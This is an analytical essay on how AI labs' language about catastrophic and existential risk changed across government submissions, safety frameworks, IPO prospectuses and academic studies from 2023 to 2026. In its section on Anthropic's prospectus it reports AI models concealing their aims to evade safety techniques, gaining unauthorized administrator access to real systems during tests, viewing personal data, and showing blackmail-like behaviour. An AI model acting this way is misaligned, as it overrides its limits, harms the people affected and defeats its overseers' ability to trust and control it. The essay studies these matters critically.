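Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and called for a new AI Action Plan. In February his science office asked the public what the plan should contain. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes the office's aim of preventing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Anyone who wrote to the office therefore knew which arguments it would welcome. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 replies in April.

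OpenAI's submission, signed by its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), opens with a quotation from Trump's executive order and soon quotes Vance too. Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in the name of the AI Safety Institute, a US government body that tested models. OpenAI's submission contains the word three times, so Platformer's other counts may also be slightly off, but none of the three uses concerns a danger from OpenAI's models.

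| Term in OpenAI's submission | Uses | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | The AI Safety Institute once; standards bodies and foreign regulators twice |
| Catastrophic, existential | 0 | |
| Security | About 40 | Mostly national security, sometimes the security of data, chips or models |
| China, PRC or CCP | More than 30 | The country, its government or its ruling party, as America's rival |
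| Freedom or freedoms | About 20 | Freedom to innovate, to learn and to use AI |

Searching only for "China" would find three uses and miss most of the references, because Lehane usually wrote "PRC" or "CCP". The word "aligned" could also mislead, because AI researchers use it for models that pursue the aims people intend, while Lehane used it for countries, which he wanted to see "aligned to democratic values".

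The submission describes some catastrophic risks as national security risks. Lehane asked the government to share classified intelligence with AI companies to help them reduce "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models". His examples were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which were also two of the four risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework at the time. He did not mention the risk of a model acting against its developer, which the framework also covered.

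OpenAI's request had changed more than its vocabulary had. In 2023 Altman wanted a regulator with the power to stop a project. In 2025 Lehane proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary" basis, and that participating companies be exempt from state rules on "frontier model security". He cited the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed as an example of such rules. He also suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact between companies and the government. Much of the rest of his proposal concerns copyright, export controls, power lines and faster government purchasing.

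The company even words its mission differently in this submission. It usually refers to artificial general intelligence and all of humanity, but in the note at the end it promises that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone".

OpenAI was still discussing safety elsewhere. In March it also published a long explanation of its approach to safety and alignment, and in April it published its revised safety framework. The three documents appeared within about six weeks and show how much OpenAI's language depended on the reader. The submission to the government is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI believed about extinction, though better evidence of what it wanted from officials.

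According to Platformer, Google argued in its submission that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Meta spent most of its submission defending models that anyone can download. It warned that restricting their export would let Chinese companies win the AI race, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model had impressed the industry that January.

Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, but to argue for testing. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when they were plainly malicious, and concluded that the government needed to be able to evaluate new models quickly. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company had presented its usual concern about dangerous models as a matter of national security.

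### How the Harvard study sorted the comments

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, analyzed all 10,068 comments. They read 45 of them closely, including those from the main labs, and used a language model to sort the full set into six worldviews:

- Accelerationists want rapid development and see regulation as an obstacle.
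- Responsible AI advocates emphasize fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators want models and data to be freely available.
- Safety advocates give priority to long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest AI supporters care most about rights, consent and who benefits.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition with other countries.

The prompt defined each worldview and listed typical phrases, but instructed the model to infer what each commenter cared about rather than rely on those phrases alone. The model had to choose a primary and a secondary worldview for each comment and justify the choice in a sentence.

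Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified comments. The models' labels matched about 99 percent of the time for type of institution and about 85 percent of the time for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, added rules for ambiguous cases, and corrected a few errors by hand. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off topic or too vague. Of the 9,583 that remained, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", which covered everyone else, from private citizens to the bank JPMorgan Chase.

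They found that frontier labs and internet platforms, such as OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, tended to be accelerationist. Older suppliers to business, such as IBM and Microsoft, more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Google showed signs of both. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's comments. Anthropic was the notable exception, as it wanted the government to require model testing if evidence emerged that models posed critical national security risks.

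Carvão and colleagues also describe Anthropic as a national security hawk. Anthropic asked for strict export controls on chips and for agreements with countries where smuggling was likely, and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime".

The agreement rates show that the sorting was fairly consistent, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Agreement on institutions was high, as expected, because a company's type is usually obvious from its name. The lower rate matters more for the labs, because it means the models disagreed about the worldview of roughly one comment in seven. The researchers measured that rate before they refined the prompt, so the final error rate could be higher or lower.

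The categories are a larger problem. The model was instructed to classify a comment as hawkish if it emphasized American leadership in international competition, and "containment" was listed as a typical phrase for both hawks and safety advocates. Each company could receive at most two labels, so one that argued for deregulation and competition with China could not also receive the safety label. A lab could therefore leave the safety category by changing its arguments, even if its fears stayed the same. The safety label is also so broad that Carvão and colleagues apply it to Intel, largely for recommending security features in computer chips, which have little to do with human extinction.

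The comments came from people who chose to write, so they can't represent the public as a whole. The model found no valid second worldview in 463 of them, and many of these expressed anger about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The researchers had no similar set of comments from 2023, so the study describes the labs' positions in early 2025 but can't measure how much those positions had changed.

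### From safety to national security

Presenting a safety problem as a security problem changes who is responsible for it. If a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, a safety framework treats the model as the source of danger and requires the developer to add safeguards or hold it back. In security language, the danger is the terrorist or hostile state that might use the model, so the natural remedies are for the government to test models, protect them from theft and keep advanced chips from its rivals.

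Both approaches could lead to the same test of the same model. They differ most over misalignment, because a model that pursues its own aims isn't acting for a foreign adversary. Accidents and a lab's own carelessness are also hard to describe as threats from an adversary.

Two governments renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

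Both institutes still worked on safety under their new names. The British institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name. The American center's new tasks included testing for cyber and biological risks and looking for hidden back doors in foreign models. Lehane had asked in March for foreign models to be tested for back doors. OpenAI may have persuaded the department, but officials worried about China could easily have had the same idea.

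In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that this way of speaking lowers safety standards. They start from the risk threshold, the level of danger a society agrees to accept from a technology. Regulators of nuclear power and aircraft set demanding thresholds long ago. For example, engineers aim to limit failures that would bring down an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours, but nobody has set a comparable figure for AI.

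Khlaaf and West argue that without such a figure, the labs have filled the gap themselves. If the alternative to deploying an unreliable system is losing a race to an enemy, almost any failure rate can seem tolerable. Armed forces may then adopt AI models that would fail the tests for other military equipment, which would make the country less secure.

They criticize the older vocabulary too, because they think speculation about existential risk also helped the labs decide which dangers counted, to the detriment of established safety engineering. In their view, a lab that replaces "existential risk" with "national security" is still using a poor standard.

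The March submissions support only part of this argument. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for lighter rules, but Anthropic used it to argue for mandatory tests, which would have been stricter than the law at the time. Since a company can use security language to ask for either weaker or stronger standards, a reader has to look at what it asks the government to do.

### Catastrophic risk returns in 2026

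In another submission to the White House science office in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised more than $400 billion of investment in data centers over three years and wanted frontier AI to "protect American national security interests", partly through use by federal agencies. A few days later, in November, it warned on its website that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and asked whether the field should slow down.

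By June 2026 OpenAI was using the graver language in its proposals to governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organization to coordinate leading AI projects and "reduce catastrophic risk". The organization could slow development so that safety and alignment could keep up. The proposal is much closer to Altman's Senate testimony than to the 2025 submissions, though he and Pachocki published it as a blog post not addressed to any one agency.

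In the same week, Amodei called for binding regulation and argued that transparency requirements were no longer enough. This went further than Anthropic's request in March 2025, which was conditional on evidence of critical national security risks. In 2026 Amodei thought that evidence existed, writing that "the risks are clearly here".

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 8, the day Altman and Pachocki published their plan. Anthropic had filed a week earlier. The two labs now had to describe the same dangers to investors.

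### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus in that statement has a section on "risk factors". Anthropic's filing became public on October 26, 2026. The company warned that without adequate safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It thought the danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponized such systems, or if the systems copied themselves or operated with a high degree of autonomy.

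The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had found the same phrase in a draft four weeks earlier, so Anthropic kept it through the final edits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges these concerns exist even "within our organization". The headline's "human extinction" is stronger than the wording she quotes, which is only "existential".

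Several other warnings are more specific:

- Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
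- Development could speed up so much that Anthropic would notice only afterward.
- A catastrophe could exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay for.

Anthropic also described incidents that had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail.

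In a prospectus, harm to people matters legally because of its effect on the shares, whereas in a safety framework it is the reason for acting. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's prospectus that begins with capabilities outrunning safety measures, moves on to safety incidents, regulators and reputation, and ends with effects that "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic added that an accident at another lab could also hurt it by provoking a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Amodei had asked governments for binding rules in June, but Anthropic had to list new rules in the prospectus as a danger to profits.

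Anthropic appealed to national security in March 2025 but later warned investors about its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained of nearly the opposite. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and played the danger down "quite a lot". The two were judging the filing by different standards. The warning is extreme compared with those of ordinary companies, which don't warn investors about the future of humanity. It is mild compared with Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, and it gives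 no probability.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. It would admit outside evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September, but would take further measures only with the rest of the industry. He understood the core business plan to be "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals. In June Anthropic had told the public that the same process might lead to a loss of control. The two descriptions are consistent, since a company can need something to compete and also fear it, but they would give investors and the public different impressions.

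### Why securities law makes the lists so long

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A very large loss can therefore be material even if it is unlikely. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, so a one percent chance of the shares becoming worthless is an expected loss of almost $10 billion.

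A company takes a greater legal risk by leaving a danger out of its prospectus than by listing one that never happens, because hardly anyone could sue over the unneeded warning. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact or omits one that it needed, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. Courts may still dismiss a claim if the prospectus clearly warned about the danger that came true, so each warning gives the company some protection.

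The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a short summary when a company's risk factors exceed 15 pages. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills puts Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But Quantinuum, whose quantum computers nobody expects to cause a catastrophe, used 50,400 words. Length mostly reflects legal caution and the complexity of the business.

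Word counts are unreliable here as well. Carpenter (2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*) found 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the company's IPO statement, but that total includes phrases such as "reputational harm", which refer to harm to the company itself.

A company can be sued for telling investors that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived such a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a security failure it already knew about. A company in Anthropic's position would run the same risk if it wrote that its models might someday break into other people's systems when they had already done so. The account of the four intrusions is stronger evidence than the sentence about humanity, because it reports facts that investors could check in court and that Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave out.

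The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the prospectus changed the meaning of Anthropic's warnings. Talking about existential risk had carried little risk for the company and had helped its reputation for caution, but it is legally liable for what it says in the prospectus's risk factors. The website is right about the liability but probably overstates how much the warning shows about what Anthropic's management believes. Anthropic's chief executive and staff had already spoken publicly about extinction, so its lawyers would have seen leaving the subject out as risky and wanted the warning included whether management put the danger at 20 percent or 0.1 percent.

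### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its S-1 in May 2026, five months before Anthropic. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes "unvarnished disclosures" about the legal troubles of the Grok chatbot. Reporters picked out SpaceX's warnings about AI risks far more immediate than human extinction, such as Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce racy images or speech with fewer safety filters. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, the company had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualized images.

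Satter, Wang and Dastin report a further warning that investigations of such images could lead to SpaceX losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". As with Anthropic's intrusions, SpaceX had to disclose what had already happened. Mills writes that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", implying that SpaceX did not. Yet Musk has called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and xAI's safety framework has a section on loss of control.

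OpenAI's draft was still confidential, and Parekh reported in October that its listing was now expected in 2027. Its lawyers will be able to read Anthropic's risk factors before they finish their own. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the warning as a model for later listings. If OpenAI left existential risk out, investors could point out that a direct competitor had considered it material and that Altman had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI's use of the phrase would therefore be weak evidence that its leaders have grown more afraid.

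## What have systematic studies of the labs' language found?

Hand-picked quotations can make a lab look more or less afraid than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by defining a set of texts, or corpus, in advance and treating every text in it the same way. Some count words. Others code passages by giving each one a label, such as "acknowledges a risk", from a fixed list. Critical discourse analysts read closely for how writers assign authority, blame and power.

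Researchers have applied these methods to the labs' websites, their chief executives' essays and their safety frameworks. But none of the researchers set out to measure how often the labs write "catastrophic" or "existential", so their results are only indirect evidence of whether the labs use those words less often than they used to.

### Counting words on OpenAI's website

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines whether OpenAI discussed its work in terms of ethics or of safety. The study covers 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website and 30 of its longer publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. It leaves out their footnotes, references and acknowledgments. It tracks 75 concepts, each a group of related words, so "safe" also covers "safety" and "safely".

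The table gives their yearly counts for five concepts in the web articles. The last column is the count for "alignment" divided by the count for "safe".

| Year | Safe | Risk | Alignment | Governance | Ethics | Alignment ÷ safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
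| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 33 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 18 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 0.06 |

OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics." Only 16 of the 424 articles contain it or a variant, and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces that OpenAI had hired a compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

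"Safe" and "risk" became far more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. "Risk" can refer to human extinction or to a chatbot giving bad advice, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI was writing more about catastrophe. Wilfley and colleagues print yearly counts for nine main terms, which don't include "catastrophic" or "existential". The text of their paper doesn't list all 75 concepts or report a figure for either word.

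### Why raw counts mislead

Between 2022 and 2024, "alignment" became a much smaller part of how OpenAI wrote about safety, although its use of the word fell only modestly, from 57 to 40. Its use of "safe" rose from 64 to 687, so the ratio of "alignment" to "safe" dropped from 0.89 to 0.06, or about one "alignment" for every 17 uses of "safe". The 2024 count for "alignment" was still eight times the highest count in any year before 2022.

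The choice of starting year matters just as much. The ratio was 0.04 in 2019, so comparing 2019 with 2024 would show a slight rise. The year 2022 is an outlier, and a few long posts about alignment research could account for much of its peak. The later fall may therefore be a return to normal rather than a retreat from the subject.

Raw counts also rise when a company publishes more. Suppose a lab uses "existential" five times in 10,000 words one year and ten times in 100,000 words the next. The count doubles, but the rate falls by 80 percent, from five uses per 10,000 words to one. Wilfley and colleagues report yearly totals rather than rates, so nobody can tell from their table how much of the growth in "safe" reflects a change of emphasis rather than an increase in published text.

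*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, found that the number of reports mentioning risks from AI rose from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, or about 23-fold. Part of this increase came from growth in the number of reports studied. The share of reports that mentioned these risks rose from 2.8 to 41.2 percent, or about 15-fold.

An incomplete final year causes the opposite error. The count for 2025 stops in July, so OpenAI's 322 uses of "safe" that year look like a fall of more than half from 2024. At the same pace, the full year would have had about 550 uses, a fall of 20 percent. A ratio between two words largely avoids both problems, because a busier website or a shorter year affects both counts. The ratio of "alignment" to "safe" was the same in the first seven months of 2025 as in 2024.

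Adjusting word counts cannot correct for changes in a word's meaning. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, but the word then came mostly from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error in which a "policy" is the system's rule for choosing its next action. By 2023 it more often meant rules for using OpenAI's products or proposals for governments. Counts of "safe" have a similar problem, since some of the uses in 2019 come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training AI agents, and some of those in 2024 come from the name of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

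Wilfley and colleagues partly address this by studying short phrases as well as single words. They used software to group phrases with similar meanings, then labelled the groups by hand. In the web articles, groups about reliability, governance, security and openness overlapped heavily. The researchers interpret this as OpenAI including many different concerns under "safety". The groups were more distinct in OpenAI's publications.

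They also found that 17.2 percent of the 180 publications they reviewed used some form of "ethic", compared with 3.8 percent of web articles. They attribute the gap to academic readers, who expect some discussion of ethics. Length may also explain it, since a research paper is usually much longer than a web article and so has more chances to contain any given word.

The strongest conclusion Wilfley and colleagues draw does not follow from their counts. They write that they identified significant "ethics washing", in which a company talks about ethics to protect its reputation without letting ethics restrict what it does. OpenAI is an odd example of this because it almost never mentions ethics. They could have made the same accusation about "safety", but they would have had to compare OpenAI's statements with its practices, which they recommend for future research.

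### Close readings of safety pages and testimony

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), collected the top 25 results for each company and screened them for relevance. Two of the researchers developed the codes together by testing them on small batches of documents, and one then coded the whole set.

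Systematic studies found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would be held accountable for harm that had already happened. Google, for example, recommended that governments be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

The companies also described AI through comparisons. Anthropic likened tests of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to test flights of new aircraft. Google explained misalignment with the example of a robot barista that has to deliver coffee as fast as possible and throws the cup. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make AI seem dangerous but manageable, and make the companies seem like the natural choice to manage it.

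Some of these themes were likely to appear whatever the companies had written, because the researchers searched for documents using the terms "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation", which are also prominent in the headings of their findings. The search terms did not determine what the companies would write about these subjects, so the finding that the companies left accountability vague is more informative than the finding that they discussed it.

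De and colleagues use "existential" loosely, which is the study's main weakness as a source for the history of the labs' terms. They count Anthropic's warning of "large-scale devastation" through deliberate misuse as an existential threat. The examples Anthropic gave in 2023 were catastrophic but far short of existential in Bostrom's sense. Under this coding, a lab could switch between "existential" and "catastrophic" without the change showing.

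The study also can't show a trend, because the researchers analyzed all the documents together, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter to pages from 2025. They acknowledge that they saw only public documents, that other readers might interpret these differently, and that someone would need to study how the language changes over time.

*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, deals more directly with existential risk. It examines Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, two interviews from the same year, and the safety pages on OpenAI's website in June 2024. Molina Avila concludes that OpenAI emphasized speculative future threats, which may divert attention from present harms, such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and lead legislators to neglect them.

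The choice of texts favored this conclusion. Molina Avila picked OpenAI after a preliminary review suggested that the company wrote a lot about catastrophic risks and little about current harms, and found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks". In the dissertation, Molina Avila acknowledges the purposeful sampling and warns that another analyst could draw different conclusions from the same material.

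The choice of which texts to study can change how a quotation reads. Molina Avila cites Altman's remark to the Senate that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" as an example of shifting attention to extreme future dangers. Altman was responding to Gary Marcus, who had complained that Altman had not named his worst fear, but Molina Avila excluded the other witnesses' testimony from the analysis. In context, the remark is better evidence that Altman was reluctant to discuss catastrophe than that he was eager to.

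The dissertation also includes evidence that OpenAI's safety pages still warned in June 2024 that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The wording came from the company's July 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team. A yearly count of new articles would record that sentence only in 2023, so a drop in such a count would not show that OpenAI had withdrawn its earlier warnings.

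### Scoring the essays of executives

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used close reading and quantitative analysis to study 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors, including Altman, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The "doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to society's problems. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk are missing because neither had published an eligible text, as Pérez-Urbina excluded most spoken remarks and anything shorter than 750 words.

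Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, counted each label per 1,000 words and multiplied the result by a weight of one or two. Some labels add to a "pro" total, P, such as those for predicting a utopia or dismissing a concern. Others add to an "anti" total, A, such as those for acknowledging a risk or proposing a remedy that isn't technological. Two scores follow:

- adherence = P − A
- balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by P + A

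In the paper's own example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (weight two) and four that overvalue efficiency (weight one). Per 1,000 words, that is three sentences of the first kind and two of the second, which add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points to P. If the text's responses to concerns add two more, P is 10. If A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The text favors the doctrine but includes some of the opposing view. A balance of zero would mean the text was completely one-sided, and 0.5 would mean it was evenly split.

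Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. Pichai moved from slightly critical of the doctrine in 2020 to strongly favorable in 2025, and the investor Vinod Khosla moved from neutral in 2017 to strongly favorable in 2024. Altman's score rose sharply between two 2024 texts, the second of which was "The Intelligence Age". Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the most critical score. Suleyman's score fell from favorable towards critical.

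Pérez-Urbina found that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledged risks, but that each time the author then justified, managed or resolved the concern in a way that supported the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. The exception, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged no concerns.

The rule for choosing texts makes the trends hard to interpret. When an author had written more than two eligible texts, Pérez-Urbina preferred two of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article. This gives a fuller picture of each author, but the two texts often differ in purpose and readership as well as date. Amodei's 2023 text explained a safety policy, while his 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", was about the good that AI could do. His score would probably have risen even if his opinions had stayed the same. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between an author's two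 texts need not reflect a change of conviction.

The evidence that enthusiasm surged after ChatGPT's release is also weaker than it looks. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts that most often dismissed or played down concerns came from this period. But so did 10 of the 14 texts in the corpus, so three or four of any five would be expected by chance. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before the release and one from after it.

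Pérez-Urbina also mentions that 18 of the 19 people on a longer list of executives and investors did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the emphasis on safety. But at least four of the 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Kevin Scott) signed the statement on extinction two months later. These four publicly accepted the danger, even though they rejected the pause or at least didn't endorse it.

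The weights for remedies work similarly. In a 1,000-word essay, a sentence warning of extinction would add one point to the anti total, and a sentence proposing research to align AI would add two to the pro total, raising adherence by one. If the author proposed an international treaty instead, the two sentences would lower adherence by three. The score therefore depends heavily on what an author wants to do about a danger. It is a poor measure of how grave the author thinks the danger is, because fear of job losses and fear of extinction count equally.

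### Tracing promises into 2026

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers more labs and more recent documents than the other studies, but it codes commitments instead of vocabulary. Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from the twelve companies that had published one, along with each company's explanation of its revisions. Zhu then compared consecutive versions to see which commitments stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or appeared for the first time.

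This method can detect changes that a word count would miss. If a company replaced "we must test every model" with "we may test every model", the counts of "test" and "model" would stay the same, but Zhu would code the commitment as weaker. A change counts as material if it affects at least one of six features, such as a commitment's scope, its threshold or the action required when a model crosses that threshold.

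Zhu coded 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own explanations often left these changes out. Under a strict standard, 64 percent of material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader could not tell from the company's explanation alone that the specific commitment had changed in that direction. Under a looser standard, which only requires the explanation to mention the kind of commitment involved, 30 percent were silent. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often than changes that strengthened one, at 70 percent against 52 percent.

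Zhu coded a commitment as weaker when a revision made it stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the 75 percent figure. The figure also gives every commitment equal weight, so removing a promise to pause development counts the same as removing a promise about paperwork.

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family coded the texts first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually. When the same model repeated the work three times, the runs agreed closely on which changes were material. As with the Harvard study's sorting of policy comments, this agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy, and no second person coded the texts independently. Nine of the 43 versions were Anthropic's own, so a Claude model was coding its developer's promises. Zhu's corrections mostly made the companies look better, changing 46 labels from silent to partly announced.

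The results concern how firmly companies commit themselves, which can change separately from how they describe the danger. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but its definition of catastrophic risk became graver.

### Agreements and gaps

The three close readings all found that labs tend to mention a danger and then present themselves, or their technology, as the way to deal with it. De and colleagues studied corporate safety pages, Molina Avila studied OpenAI's testimony and website, and Pérez-Urbina studied executives' essays. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of their material overlaps and all three used critical discourse analysis, a method of looking for ways powerful speakers justify their position. A lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe and was working to prevent it would also mention the danger and then its remedy.

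The studies report different trends that could both be true. Wilfley and colleagues counted 45 uses of "risk" on OpenAI's website in 2022 and 386 in 2024, while Altman's writing became markedly more enthusiastic in 2024. But Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal site, which their count did not cover. The company could easily have published more about risk, for example in reports on its new products, while its chief executive wrote more about prosperity.

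No study seems to have counted "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" across several labs and years. The claim that OpenAI moved away from the gravest words between 2023 and 2025 is therefore still based on a few prominent texts. Nobody has measured whether the louder warnings of 2026 reversed that trend. Zhu's data extend into 2026, but the other studies of the labs end in 2025 or earlier, before the Hugging Face intrusion and the calls to slow down.

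A useful count would separate documents by type, because a year with many system cards and few essays would otherwise look like a change of tone. It would report uses per 10,000 words, and people would read a sample of the results to check what each word referred to. It would also track replacements, such as OpenAI's change from "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm", which would look like a sharp decline in a search for "catastrophic" alone.

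## Why do the labs choose the words they do?

Labs seldom explain why they use one term for danger instead of another, so critics, journalists and analysts have offered their own explanations. The table lists five common ones. Each rests on assumptions about what a lab thinks or wants, and predicts a different pattern of words.

| Explanation | Premises | Words it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders write what they think, and they change their minds when the evidence changes. | Graver words after worse test results or incidents, and much the same words for every reader |
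| Marketing | Customers and investors pay for powerful technology, and a dangerous product sounds powerful. | The gravest words near launches and fundraising, mostly about abilities that customers want |
| Shaping regulation | Officials write rules for the dangers they hear about, so a lab that describes the danger can influence the rules. | Grave words about future systems, along with requests for rules that spare the lab or burden its rivals |
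| Adaptation to the government | Labs need contracts, permits and goodwill, and each government favors different language. | Changes soon after elections, mainly in documents for officials |
| Legal caution | Courts can hold a company to what it has written. | Guarded essays, careful definitions and long lists of warnings for investors |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same sentence. An executive who fears extinction may still write "catastrophic risk" because a lawyer or lobbyist prefers it. The reason for a change in wording matters because a company whose beliefs have changed should eventually act differently, while one that is only addressing a new audience need not.

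### Sincere belief

The warnings began before the labs had products to sell. Altman called superhuman machines a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before he had an AI lab to promote. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, considers such early remarks a good guide to what the founders thought. Lovely also asked a lab employee, who had discussed the danger privately with nearly everyone relevant, whether the founders took it seriously. The employee replied, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This is one anonymous insider's account, but it is consistent with how early the warnings began.

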